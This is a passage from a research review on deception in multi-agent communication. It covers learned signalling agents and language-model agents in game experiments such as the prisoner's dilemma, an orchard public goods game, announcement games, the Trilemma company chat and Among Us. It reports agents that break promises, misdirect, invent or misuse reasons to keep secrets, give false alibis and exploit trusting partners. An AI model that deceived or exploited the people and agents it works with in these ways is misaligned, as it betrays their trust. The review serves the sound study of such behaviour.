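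Cao and colleagues also tested whether it helps an agent to know who it is dealing with, by training one agent against a community of ten, sometimes with name tags. A self-interested agent that moved second and could see proposals earned 76% of its possible reward from the community's one cooperative member without name tags, and 95% with them. Recognising individuals thus helped a self-interested agent exploit the member that was willing to give things away, whereas it could protect babblers from a drongo that keeps changing its call.

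### A game with adjustable conflict

Negotiation involves many difficulties besides conflict, so Noukhovitch and colleagues also built a simpler game in which they could set the amount of conflict exactly. The sender sees its target, a random point on a circle, and sends one symbol. The receiver responds by choosing an angle. The receiver's target, which it cannot see, is b degrees further around the circle. Each agent's loss is the distance between the chosen angle and its own target.

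Suppose the sender's target is 40° and b is 60°, so the receiver's target is 100°. If the receiver names 100°, it loses nothing and the sender loses 60. If it names 70°, each loses 30. If the receiver has no information, it can only guess, and each agent loses 90 on average.

| Bias b | Sender's loss if the receiver hits its own target | Each agent's loss if the receiver names the midpoint | Each agent's average loss without information |
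|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 60° | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 90° | 90 | 45 | 90 |
| 120° | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| 180° | 180 | 90 | 90 |

At 0° the agents have the same goal, and at 180° one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Below 90° the sender gains from being understood even if the receiver keeps the whole benefit, but above 90° the sender gains only if the receiver compromises, which the receiver has no incentive to do in a single round.

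Noukhovitch and colleagues trained pairs of networks at seven levels of bias, using 100 combinations of training settings at each level. The less the agents' interests agreed, the less information the symbols conveyed. At a bias of 120°, information transfer was erratic and negligible, and at 180° the messages became uninformative after some early instability. Both the trend and the existence of a limit beyond which communication fails agree with Crawford and Sobel's theory.

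However, the agents do not seem to have reached the kind of equilibrium the theory describes. In the budget game, each interval had to be longer than the last by four times the bias. On a circle, the last arc borders the first, so the arcs cannot keep getting longer all the way round. So no fixed code that divides the circle into two or more arcs, with one answer for each, can be an equilibrium at any bias above zero. Noukhovitch and colleagues do not analyse the game's equilibria, but they report that the agents generally never settled on one strategy. The agents' messages carried information while both sides kept adjusting, rather like the cycling populations Wagner studied.

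### When the receiver exploits the sender

Noukhovitch and colleagues next let the sender transmit any number instead of choosing a symbol. The sender's network produced an average and a spread, and the message was a random draw from the bell curve they define. By the usual measure, the sum of the two losses, the agents communicated much better than before. But at 120° and 150°, the receiver in the best runs landed almost exactly on its own target, and the sender lost about 120 or 150, more than it would have lost with no channel.

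This is the reverse of deception, because the receiver extracts information that the sender would be better off hiding. Biologists call such one-sided effects manipulation, whichever side gains. Noukhovitch and colleagues count a transfer of information as communication only when it benefits both agents.

The sum of the agents' losses can't distinguish a one-sided outcome from an even one. At a bias of 120°, losses of 0 and 120 have the same sum as losses of 60 and 60. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore recommend adding the squares of the losses when choosing between training settings, which gives 14,400 for the one-sided outcome and 7,200 for the even one. They warn that the best run by this score can still be one-sided, so researchers should also look at each agent's loss.

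The sender revealed too much partly because of a detail of training. It controlled how vague its message was by setting the spread of a bell curve, and a wider curve blurred the message more. When Noukhovitch and colleagues had the network learn the logarithm of the variance (the square of the spread) instead of the variance itself, exploitation became much rarer and the losses more even. The original senders apparently had trouble learning how much to blur their messages. The receiver may also have had an advantage because it could calculate how a small change in its answer would alter its loss, while the sender had to estimate the effect of changing its message by trial and error. But the same was true with symbols, so this can't explain the difference by itself.

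The experiment is therefore poor evidence that continuous messages generally favour the receiver, and some runs with symbols were also one-sided. But it does show that the form of a message can determine who gains from a channel, even when the agents' interests stay the same.

It also doesn't show what effect a larger vocabulary has. The senders had 64, 128 or 256 symbols, but Noukhovitch and colleagues chose the number along with the other training settings and did not compare results across sizes. Even 64 symbols would have been plenty, since they can divide the circle into arcs of 5.6° and keep the average error to 1.4°. The negotiation experiment doesn't isolate the effect of capacity either, because its two channels also differed in whether messages were binding and whether they had a meaning from the start. A direct test would fix the bias at, say, 60° and train separate pairs with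 2, 8, 64 and 512 symbols. The results with continuous messages show why it should also record each agent's loss separately.

### One self-interested agent in a cooperative team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that had already learned to rely on each other's messages. Teams of 6 or 16 agents moved around a grid, each seeing only its surroundings. They sent lists of numbers to nearby teammates, which combined them and passed them on. In two tasks, agents earned rewards for being the first to visit a cell. In the third, each agent had to reach its own goal without sharing a cell with another agent.

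Once a team had learned to cooperate, Blumenkamp and Prorok replaced one member with an agent trained to maximize only its own reward. The rest of the team could not learn during this training, but could learn again in a final stage.

| Task | Newcomer's reward without messages | With messages | After the team relearned | Teammates' average with the newcomer's messages | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
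| Visiting all cells | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Visiting half the grid | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching goals | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Messages raised the newcomer's reward by between 112% and 229%. To see what it was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to take a cooperative agent's message and reconstruct what the agent had seen. When given the newcomer's messages, this network produced false pictures of the newcomer's surroundings and of the cells it had visited. The newcomer's teammates still read messages in the old code, and their internal estimates of which cells the team had visited also became wrong. So the messages misled them even if the newcomer was using an honest code of its own.

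The newcomer learned to mislead its teammates because they were competing for the same cells, even though nobody rewarded it for misleading them. When Blumenkamp and Prorok split the grid so that agents did not compete, it made no difference whether the newcomer could send messages.

The newcomer had two large advantages. Its teammates could not at first learn to distrust it, and when they later could, its reward fell below what it had earned without messages. Its training method also used access to the insides of its teammates' networks to calculate how each change to its messages would shift their actions. An agent that meets strangers would normally have to discover this by trial and error. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case in which both sides keep learning for later work, so the experiment does not show whether the newcomer could have found new lies as fast as the team learned to ignore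 the old ones.

### Deception by planning

The agents described so far found misleading signals through selection or reward. The agents in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) work out misleading signals in advance by predicting how another agent will reason. A buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller watches and sets prices for both fruits, and then the buyer buys one. The two fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, and so do their distances and prices.

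Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and the orange 8, and the buyer values the apple at 1 and the orange at 9. A simple buyer compares value with distance and takes the orange. The seller infers that the orange must be worth at least 8 to this buyer and charges 8 for it. If the buyer takes the apple instead, the seller infers only that the apple is worth more than 2, and the best price for it is then 5, which makes the orange 5 as well. (The full model also lets buyers make random errors, which this example ignores.)

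| First choice | Gain from the first fruit | Gain from buying an orange later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 9 − 8 = 1 | 9 − 8 = 1 | 2 |
| Apple | 1 − 2 = −1 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 3 |

A buyer that can predict the seller's reasoning takes the apple, because it loses 2 by sending the false signal but saves 3 on the price. In the full model, such buyers nearly always choose a fruit that is very close, whichever they prefer, so their choice conveys almost nothing about their preference.

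A more sophisticated seller expects this. When the chosen fruit was very close, it ignores the choice and charges the same prices as before. When the buyer has walked a long way, the seller still takes the choice as strong evidence of what the buyer likes, because faking a preference would take too much walking. A buyer that anticipates the sceptical seller has little room to deceive and does so only slightly, mainly when the two fruits are about equally far away.

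All this happens without language, on a channel that carries at most one bit, the choice between two fruits. The agents also did not have to learn any of it from experience, because Alon and colleagues gave each agent a correct account of the other's goals and assumed that the other was exactly one step less sophisticated. An agent that misjudges its partner can be too suspicious. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* reports simulations in which overly cautious agents came to believe that a straightforward partner was tricking them, and did worse as a result.

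Agents can also mislead others without a separate channel when they move around a shared world. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) devised a game in which one team must rescue a general and another must find and kill him. Players cannot send messages and mostly do not know who is on which side. The researchers gave some agents a bonus for any action that the agents estimated would make an observer less confident of their true role. These agents deceived others and performed better in the game. But because the bonus rewarded deception directly, the result is weaker evidence about when deception arises by itself than the experiments in which it was only a means to food or territory.

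### Does anyone act on the message?

A message can deceive only if the receiver takes it into account. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found that messages can look meaningful without affecting the receiver. In each round, two networks saw a new payoff table, exchanged messages and then each chose an action. The sender's messages predicted its next action well above chance, which most researchers would have taken as a sign of communication.

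Lowe and colleagues then trained agents with every message scrambled before it arrived. These agents could not have learned anything from each other's messages, yet the messages still predicted the sender's actions equally well.

| Actions available to each agent | Link between message and sender's action | Link when messages were scrambled | Link with separate networks for messages and actions | Rounds in which changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent |
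|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 99.9% |

The link between an agent's messages and its actions, measured as mutual information, came from the networks' design. One network chose both the action and the message, so as it learned to sort rounds by the best action, its messages became sorted in the same way. When separate networks chose the action and the message, the link almost disappeared. Receivers ignored the messages because they could already predict the other agent's action from the payoffs.

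Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, when messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, when messages change what the receiver does. They recommend testing for positive listening directly by replacing one message with another, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the receiver's choice changes. Comparing messages with receivers' actions over many rounds can miss positive listening. For example, if a message truthfully announces the sender's action, the best reply may be the first action in half of the rounds and the second in the rest. Messages and replies then look unrelated on average, even though the receiver acts on every message.

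Counts of deception require the same care. A study that compares an agent's messages with the facts could find many false ones that no other agent reads. It could also miss effective deception if the receiver's response depends on the situation. Switching off the channel can also give misleading results, since a network may behave strangely just because its input has changed.

Two agents can communicate successfully without understanding a signal in the same way. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that always shared the same reward, so none had a reason to deceive. The sender saw the state but not the receiver's action, and the receiver saw only the signal. All the groups learned to coordinate perfectly, but in some, the agents used the same signal differently. For example, one agent might send x in the first state while its partner sends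 x in the second, and each learns to respond correctly to the other.

In the experiments, agents that started without a language could not coordinate successfully with partners they had not met before. Shared meanings were certain to emerge only in groups of at least three agents that all interacted with one another. In a pair, an observer who learned one agent's code and used it to interpret the other's messages would record honest messages as false.

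## Does a free channel make language-model agents more deceptive?

Language models already share a language, so they can lie in their first message, while networks that start without a language must first learn to use signals. To find out whether a free channel makes language models more deceptive, researchers can run the same game with and without messages, then compare how often agents exploit each other and who ends up with the gains. These measures are more useful than the number of lies, which almost any channel will raise because an agent that cannot send messages cannot lie.

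Talking usually helps people cooperate in social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all do. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) ranks communication among the strongest aids to cooperation in these games.

### A liar whose partner can retaliate

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested copies of one small model, Gemma-3-12B, in the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned 0. Each game lasted 30 rounds, though the agents did not know this. A random error reversed 10% of choices, so an agent could not be sure that a partner's defection was deliberate.

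The prompt gave each agent one of three personas. The deceptive persona cared more about its own payoff and could consider misleading its opponent. The benevolent one valued both payoffs equally and did not wish to deceive. The neutral one tried only to maximise its own payoff. Each pairing played 15 games without communicating and 15 in which each agent could send one sentence per round.

The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, the neutral agents broke 1.1%, and the benevolent agents broke none. All three used the same channel, so the persona accounts for nearly all of the lying. Messages from neutral and benevolent agents conveyed about half a bit of information about the sender's next action, while those from deceptive agents conveyed 0.02 bits.

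The agents earned little from their false promises. Allowing for the random errors, a deceiver would average 4.41 points a round against a partner that always tried to cooperate. Two agents that always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 each, and two that always tried to defect would average 1.29. The next table gives the average payoffs that Tirapongprasert and colleagues report. They do not say which condition the payoffs come from, but the pattern fits their results with messages.

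| Persona | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Deceptive agents did worst against every kind of partner, with payoffs not far above the level for constant defection. In their messages, they promised cooperation or blamed deliberate defections on error. But a cooperative agent defects by accident only about three times in 30 rounds, so an agent that defects most of the time soon can't plausibly blame error. Its partner can then defect too, and the deceiver loses the cooperation it was exploiting.

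Messages also helped honest agents recover from accidents. Without messages, two neutral agents could keep retaliating until they defected permanently. Messages let an agent say that it wanted to cooperate again, and its partner had reason to believe it. After both had defected, the chance that a neutral agent returned to cooperation rose from 9% without messages to 22% with them. Deceptive agents played much like a program that always defects, whether or not they could talk. Part of their disadvantage therefore came from the channel making honesty more rewarding.

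Tirapongprasert and colleagues then calculated which personas would spread if each grew in proportion to its payoff. They repeated the calculation on 2,000 resamplings of their games. Without messages, an all-deceptive population was stable in 26% of the resamplings. With messages, the deceptive persona died out, and a benevolent population was stable in 70%. The evidence that deceptive agents die out is stronger than the evidence that benevolent agents prevail, because benevolent agents beat neutral ones by only 0.01 when the partner was neutral.

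### A liar that nobody can exclude

The same model and personas produced a very different result in a public goods game, where everyone shares a benefit whether or not they helped produce it. Four agents share an orchard. In each round, an agent either harvests, splitting the available apples with the other harvesters, or cleans up waste and earns nothing. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners are enough to keep it from growing. If too much waste builds up, the apple supply shrinks and can fall to zero.

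Tirapongprasert and colleagues placed one newcomer among three residents with a different persona. The table gives the average number of apples per round.

| Newcomer and residents | Newcomer, silent | Newcomer, with messages | Each resident, silent | Each resident, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive among benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Deceptive among neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
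| Neutral among benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |
| Benevolent among neutral | 2.03 | 2.17 | 2.45 | 2.07 |

When agents could exchange messages, a newcomer with a deceptive persona earned almost five times as much among benevolent residents as a neutral newcomer did. Without messages, it did no better than the neutral one, so the advantage depended on both the persona and the channel.

In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive agent had pledged to clean. The residents responded by cleaning more often, in 71–78% of rounds instead of 62–63%. That raised the average number of residents cleaning from about 1.9 to between 2.1 and 2.3, just above the two needed to keep waste from growing. The deceiver could then harvest without the orchard collapsing. The whole group produced slightly more, but the deceiver took more than the entire increase.

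The games differ in how a victim can respond to a lie. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can stop cooperating with the one partner that cheated it. In the orchard, residents who stop cleaning also damage their own harvest, and they cannot keep the cheat away from the apples.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also suggest that blame was more anonymous in the orchard, because messages went to the whole group and no particular agent had to challenge a liar. But the prompt listed each agent's past actions, so the residents could see who had harvested but had no way to punish the cheat. Still, the two games differ in the number of players and the audience for messages as well as in payoffs. Letting the residents vote to bar an agent from harvesting would test the explanation more directly.

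### How many broken promises hurt anyone?

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six games with three to five players. Each game was played once. The model read the rules, an announcement it had supposedly made and the other players' announcements, then chose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

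Shi and colleagues classified each broken promise by its effect on the model and on the group, assuming that everyone else did as they had announced. Averaging their published rates across models and group sizes gives this breakdown:

| Effect on the model | Effect on the group | Share of all scenarios | Share of broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | No harm | 29% | 52% |
| Gain | Harm | 16% | 28% |
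| No gain | Harm or no change | 9% | 15% |
| No gain | Benefit | 3% | 5% |

Between 28% and 43% of broken promises therefore harmed the group, depending on how many of those in the third row did. Harmless ones were common because of how some of the games work. In one game, the group's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes. If you have announced an effort of 5 and somebody else has announced 2, dropping to 2 saves you effort without reducing the others' reward.

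The overall rate also depends heavily on the payoffs. In Shi and colleagues' public goods game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. With three players, a contributed token returns only half a token to its owner, so a player that maximizes its own payoff contributes nothing. The six possible announcements, from 0 to 5, were equally common, so such a player would break five out of six promises, or 83%, even if it ignored them. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B all broke exactly 83%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 42%, and the smaller Qwen3-30B broke none.

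The four models at 83% acted as if the announcement did not matter, which is different from using it to mislead someone. The researchers had written the announcements, and the prompt told the models to maximise their payout. The experiment also had no version without announcements, so it cannot show what the channel added. It shows that a public commitment did little to restrain several models, while others gave up some of their payoff to keep it.

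Shi and colleagues suggest that models willing to break an assigned promise would probably break their own. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, let groups of five agents write their own announcements over ten rounds. The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the minimum-effort game to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick in a game about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. Each model's rate varied widely from game to game.

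A very high rate of broken announcements can be harmless. In the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in this game, and Llama agents broke 98.4%. The GPT agents ordered the expensive dish and earned 2 each. The Llama agents mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which benefited the others in the group, and they earned 2.99 each.

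The two experiments also differ on whether models know they are breaking a promise. In the one-shot games, most models usually gave reasons that showed little or no awareness of it. In the repeated games, agents had often planned to break their announcements before making them. Where broken announcements were most common, they had planned this in over 90% of cases. But the first experiment asked only for brief reasons after the fact, while the second asked each agent beforehand what it would do and what it would say. The 90% figure may partly reflect that question, and a short explanation that omits the promise is weak evidence that the model was unaware of breaking it.

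### What permission and memory change

In the resource game studied by Bhandary and colleagues, 20 GPT-5-mini agents build industry and military forces, attack neighbours to seize their industry, and draw on a shared natural stock. If the stock runs out, everyone loses. Before each turn, an agent can declare whom it will attack, if anyone. Even without permission to lie, 44% of declarations did not match what the agent then did, and this share rose to 65% when the prompt said lying was allowed.

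Most of this increase came from diversions, in which an agent named one target and attacked another. Diversions rose from 17% to 34% of declarations. Bluffs, in which an agent announced an attack and did not carry it out, rose by only a few percentage points. Backstabs, in which an agent promised peace and then attacked, stayed between about 0.4% and 2%. This figure is a share of all declarations, so it may be low because agents rarely promised peace rather than because they kept their promises.

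The 44% may overstate intentional deception. An agent declares its plans a turn in advance, and by the time it acts, the target may have built up its forces or left the game. An honest change of plan would then count as a bluff or a diversion. The increase to 65% is better evidence of deliberate lying, because permission to lie should not affect how often circumstances change. However, it is evidence about the effect of the instruction, not the channel.

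Bhandary and colleagues also ran the game without declarations to isolate the channel's effect. With declarations, the shared stock ran out in 7% of runs instead of 40%, but the average share of agents surviving fell from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run. They conclude that declarations reorganised the conflict instead of calming it. The channel would therefore suit a designer who cared more about protecting the stock than individual agents.

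In some runs, the prompt also summarised how truthful each neighbour's past declarations had been:

| Permission to lie | Memory of neighbours' truthfulness | Shared stock left | Agents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% | 26% |
| No | Yes | 54% | 32% |
| Yes | No | 46% | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 61% | 47% |

Memory barely changed the overall rate of lying or the number of attacks, but it reduced backstabbing. This may be because a backstab gives the victim a reason to retaliate, whereas a neighbour has little reason to punish a bluff, since the threatened attack never comes. With memory, the share of runs in which the stock ran out also fell from 13% to zero. Permission to lie was associated with more survivors and a larger remaining stock, so the group did not do worse when agents lied more.

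The agents in Shi and colleagues' repeated games had a memory too. After every round, they rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 and saw their own ratings before planning the next. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma but 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% in all ten rounds. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must accept a loss to save the group from a larger one, GPT-5.2 broke more announcements as the game went on. Every group had this memory, so these trends could also come from seeing the payoffs or from repetition.

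Honest announcements did not always lead to cooperation. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 played the diner's dilemma, both started by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4, but they still earned 2 points a round.

Memory also failed to protect a trusting agent. One Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 a round while the others averaged 2.37, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. Llama tended to treat the others' announcements as commitments, while the GPT agents ordered the expensive dish whatever anyone announced. When Llama heard everyone else's announcements before making its own, it earned only 0.23.

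A good reputation can also be an advantage in itself. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) followed five agents through 188 games of *Avalon*, in which some players secretly work against the group. The agents remembered earlier games, and those with good reputations received 46% more invitations to join teams. But the game reassigned roles at random each time, and agents described the same player as straightforward in a good role and subtle in an evil one. A good reputation could therefore help a player that is now working against the group.

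### Steadier agents or more honest ones?

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, report a much more favourable effect of free messages. They had four small models play four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for ten rounds at a time. Over about 19,200 pairings, messages cut the share of rounds in which an agent changed its action from 63.8% to 18.9%. The results for the prisoner's dilemma, which used the same payoffs as Tirapongprasert and colleagues, were:

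| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 42% | 72% |
| Only one cooperated | 33% | 20% |
| Both defected | 25% | 8% |
| Average points per agent per round | 2.34 | 2.74 |

Agents exploited each other's cooperation less often when they could talk. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' neutral agents also cooperated more when they could exchange messages.

But these results do not show that the messages were honest. Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents repeated the same action, so an agent that defected in every round would count as perfectly consistent. Their prompt also told agents not to discuss or disclose their actions or strategies in messages. An agent that obeyed could not promise to cooperate and then break that promise. It could still express vague goodwill, which is difficult to score as true or false.

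Some of the steadying effect may not come from communication. Without messages, more than 80% of Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 agents changed action every round, so these models had unusually large room to become steadier. Lorè and colleagues also replayed individual decisions with the current message replaced by irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue." This text steadied Falcon 3's next choice about as much as a real message did, and Qwen's a little over half as much. The replays held the earlier history fixed, so they do not explain the full change over ten rounds, but they show that extra text alone can alter a model's choices.

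More cooperation and more lying can also occur together. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that cooperation in groups without a manager rose from 59% without messages to 92% when agents could address the whole group. Grok accounted for much of the change, rising from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen reached only 62% even with every form of communication available, and it lied while defecting, with a deception rate of 20.3%. Neither the average cooperation rate nor the number of lies would show both effects.

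The studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things and give agents different reasons to lie. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' deceptive persona encouraged deception, Shi and colleagues' one-shot games rewarded many departures from an assigned announcement, and Lorè and colleagues' prompt discouraged the statements that could have been lies. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) similarly attributes much of its agents' behaviour to the game and its incentives rather than to communication alone. In *Four Bridges* and MixTalk, changing what receivers knew or could check also altered deception, even though the agents could talk throughout.

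Rates from different studies are also hard to compare, even when the agents wrote their own messages and had no instruction or permission to lie. Gemma's neutral persona broke 1.1% of its promises to a single partner that could retaliate in the next round. Llama broke 98.6% of its announcements in the bar game, where an agent gains by going only if most of the others stay home. Both channels were free and unverified, but an agent in the bar game has a reason to say it is going, to keep others away, and a reason to change its mind after hearing their plans.

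## Does the form of a message change how language models deceive?

Free text lets an agent lie, hedge, omit and reassure in a single message. A list of numbers allows less of this, and an agent that can only move around a map cannot use words. Researchers have compared several such forms, though few have changed the form while keeping everything else the same.

### Numbers instead of words

People in the laboratory revealed more of the truth when they could type than when they set a number on a slider. *When Numbers Start Talking* makes a related comparison with language models. Two copies of one model played the prisoner's dilemma or one of three other games with weaker reasons to defect. The prompt described each agent as cooperative or selfish. Before choosing, the agents stayed silent, wrote to each other in English, or saw messages of ten numbers with up to three digits each. The numbers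 came from agents told to send the other a message, agents told only to output random numbers, or a random number generator outside the game. Four models played a total of 26,880 games of one or ten rounds.

No form of message raised cooperation consistently. The table shows some of the clearest differences in the prisoner's dilemma, with last-round cooperation given for ten-round games.

| Model and pair | Rounds | Cooperation with English | Cooperation in the comparison |
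|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, both selfish | 1 | 14% | 0% in silence |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, both selfish | 1 | 2% | 53% with decimal messages |
| DeepSeek-V3, both selfish | 1 | 33% | 74% in all other conditions |
| GPT-4o, one selfish | 10 | 53% | 19% with numbers of any kind |
| DeepSeek-V3, both selfish | 10 | 18% | 96% with numbers of any kind |

The number channel was restricted in form but not narrow. Ten numbers from 0 to 999 can carry about 100 bits, and the receiver had only a one-bit choice to make. The agents used little of this capacity. Entropy measures how unpredictable the numbers were, from 0 if they were all the same to 1 if all the numbers that appeared were equally common. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o's decimal messages scored 0.39, its "random" numbers 0.96 and the generator's 0.98. A score of 0.39 here amounts to about 2 bits per number, out of a possible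 10. Two numbers, 1 and 0, made up 82% of what GPT-4o sent. In this version, 1 was the penalty for cooperating together and 0 was the penalty for defecting against a cooperator. The other models also favoured a few numbers, mostly from the payoffs.

The researchers checked whether receivers responded to messages by testing whether an agent's choice was related to the most common number in the message it had received. They repeated the test for each combination of model, game, pair of personalities and number format. In one-round games, they found a significant relation in 21 of 60 combinations when agents had been told to communicate, and in 23 of 57 when agents had been told to produce random numbers. They found none in 53 combinations when the numbers came from the generator. Chance would produce about three in each case.

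This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test pools the choices of both agents. In a mixed pair, the selfish agent always receives the cooperative agent's numbers, and the cooperative agent always receives the selfish agent's. If the two personalities favour different numbers, messages and choices could be related even if neither agent read the messages it received. Each agent also saw the numbers it sent, which may have affected both its own choice and its partner's reply. Lowe and colleagues' test of swapping messages would rule out these explanations. In 18 of GPT-4o's 50 one-round stag hunts between mixed pairs, the agents exchanged the same two messages, a row of 4s and a row of 3s. The cooperative agent cooperated in nine of these games and defected in the other nine.

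Even meaningless messages could change behaviour. When the generator's numbers appeared as messages, cooperation between Mistral Large's cooperative agents in the one-round prisoner's dilemma fell to 59%, from 95% in the other conditions. Irrelevant sentences also changed some models' behaviour in Lorè and colleagues' games.

None of these figures measures deception. The numbers the agents sent had no agreed meaning, so no message could be false, and the researchers did not record what receivers expected their partners to do. Low cooperation does not imply lying either. In one English exchange, GPT-4o's selfish agent openly argued for defection and then defected.

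### When nobody asks for a reason

*Trilemma* offers a better test of deception because its agents hold records that contradict some of their claims. In a simulated company chat, personal agents divide two projects among four employees. Bob has to be on one of the projects, but he has harassed Alice and Carol, and each has told friends in confidence that she will not work with him. Their agents therefore usually compete for the other project, although both women are poorly prepared for it. The agents have instructions not to reveal what their employees have said in private.

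In the standard version, the agent chairing the discussion presses anyone who refuses a project to name the actual obstacle. In another version, it does not press. The results for five models were:

| Share of agents | Chair presses for reasons | Chair does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Made a false claim | 30% | 13% |
| Misdirected without a false claim | 41% | 52% |
| Did not deceive | 24% | 26% |
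| Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | 34% | 18% |
| Revealed the lack of preparation | 13% | 4% |

(The first three rows leave out the few agents that wanted the project with Bob.) Removing the questions cut false claims by more than half and roughly halved the share of agents that revealed the real reason, but it hardly changed the share that did not deceive. A direct question seems to make evasion harder, so some agents lie instead and others tell the truth. This fits *Four Bridges*, where outright denials rose once everyone knew that one agent had the information, but here the researchers changed the questioning itself.

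The wording of the question may matter too. The chair's request listed some possible obstacles, including "a colleague". The researchers read the reasoning of 38 agents that had disclosed private information. Of the 14 that had seen the list, 10 treated it as permission to say the obstacle was a colleague. The list gave them a true but incomplete answer. But the sample included only agents that disclosed something, so it cannot show how many others saw the list and disclosed nothing.

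Telling the agents to be honest achieved less. Under a stricter confidentiality rule, the researchers added an instruction never to lie on the employee's behalf. With this instruction, the number of agents out of 100 that made false claims fell from 30 to 28, but the number that misdirected rose from 34 to 38. The number that made a false claim without first acknowledging in their reasoning that it was false rose from 9 to 16.

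Agents could also deceive with a claim that would pass a check. In another version, a colleague asked for Alice's help at the only hour when Bob was free to meet. Alice's agent gave this clash as a reason for not taking Bob's project in 28 of 70 runs. The appointment was real and on the calendar, but the reason was misleading, because when Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, her agent declined that hour or asked to move the appointment in 58 of 62 runs. A model that seldom invents reasons may still use a misleading one that is available. In the standard version, 11 of 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents made no deceptive statement, but here the model presented the appointment as fixed in 8 of 10 runs.

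### Does free text favour vagueness?

In the text version of *Among Us*, 91% of the deceptive utterances were vague rather than false. The experiment had no version with fixed messages for comparison, so it is unclear whether free text steers models towards equivocation. Equivocation was also the most common label for crew members, who had no killings to hide, so the labels may partly reflect how Llama 3.2 ordinarily talks.

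Vague statements were more frequent in games where more players were voted out, with a correlation of 0.56. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion. However, each of these votes follows a meeting, so games with more of them probably had more talk of all kinds. The frequency of vague statements did not predict who won.

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of the same game, found almost the opposite. It put eight agents, two of them impostors, into a three-dimensional version built in *Minecraft*. The agents ran on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. They could talk freely in meetings but not while moving around, doing tasks or killing. Another model labelled 23 kinds of deceptive act, such as giving a false alibi, pretending to do a task or fleeing after a kill.

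For the six models whose acts Ahn and colleagues compared in detail, false statements made up 29% to 51% of all deceptive acts, and equivocation made up 1% or less. Among spoken acts alone, false statements made up 91% to 98%.

Part of the gap comes from differences in labelling. Ahn and colleagues' equivocation category covers only two tactics, conceding a point as a defence and stressing one's own honesty, and they class hedged speech as concealment. But even together, equivocation and concealment never exceed 4% of a model's deceptive acts. The models and game worlds also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause. Still, impostors could write freely in both experiments, so free text alone does not make models prefer vagueness to lies.

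### Deceiving without words

For five of the six models, most deceptive acts in the *Minecraft* games involved no speech. In 192 matches played by GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.6-27B, the acts that correlated most strongly with an impostor win were killing when no witness was near (0.43), fleeing afterwards (0.41) and leaving the body unreported (0.27). The highest correlation for a spoken act was 0.21, for turning a target's own words against it. Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception contributed more to winning than verbal deception did.

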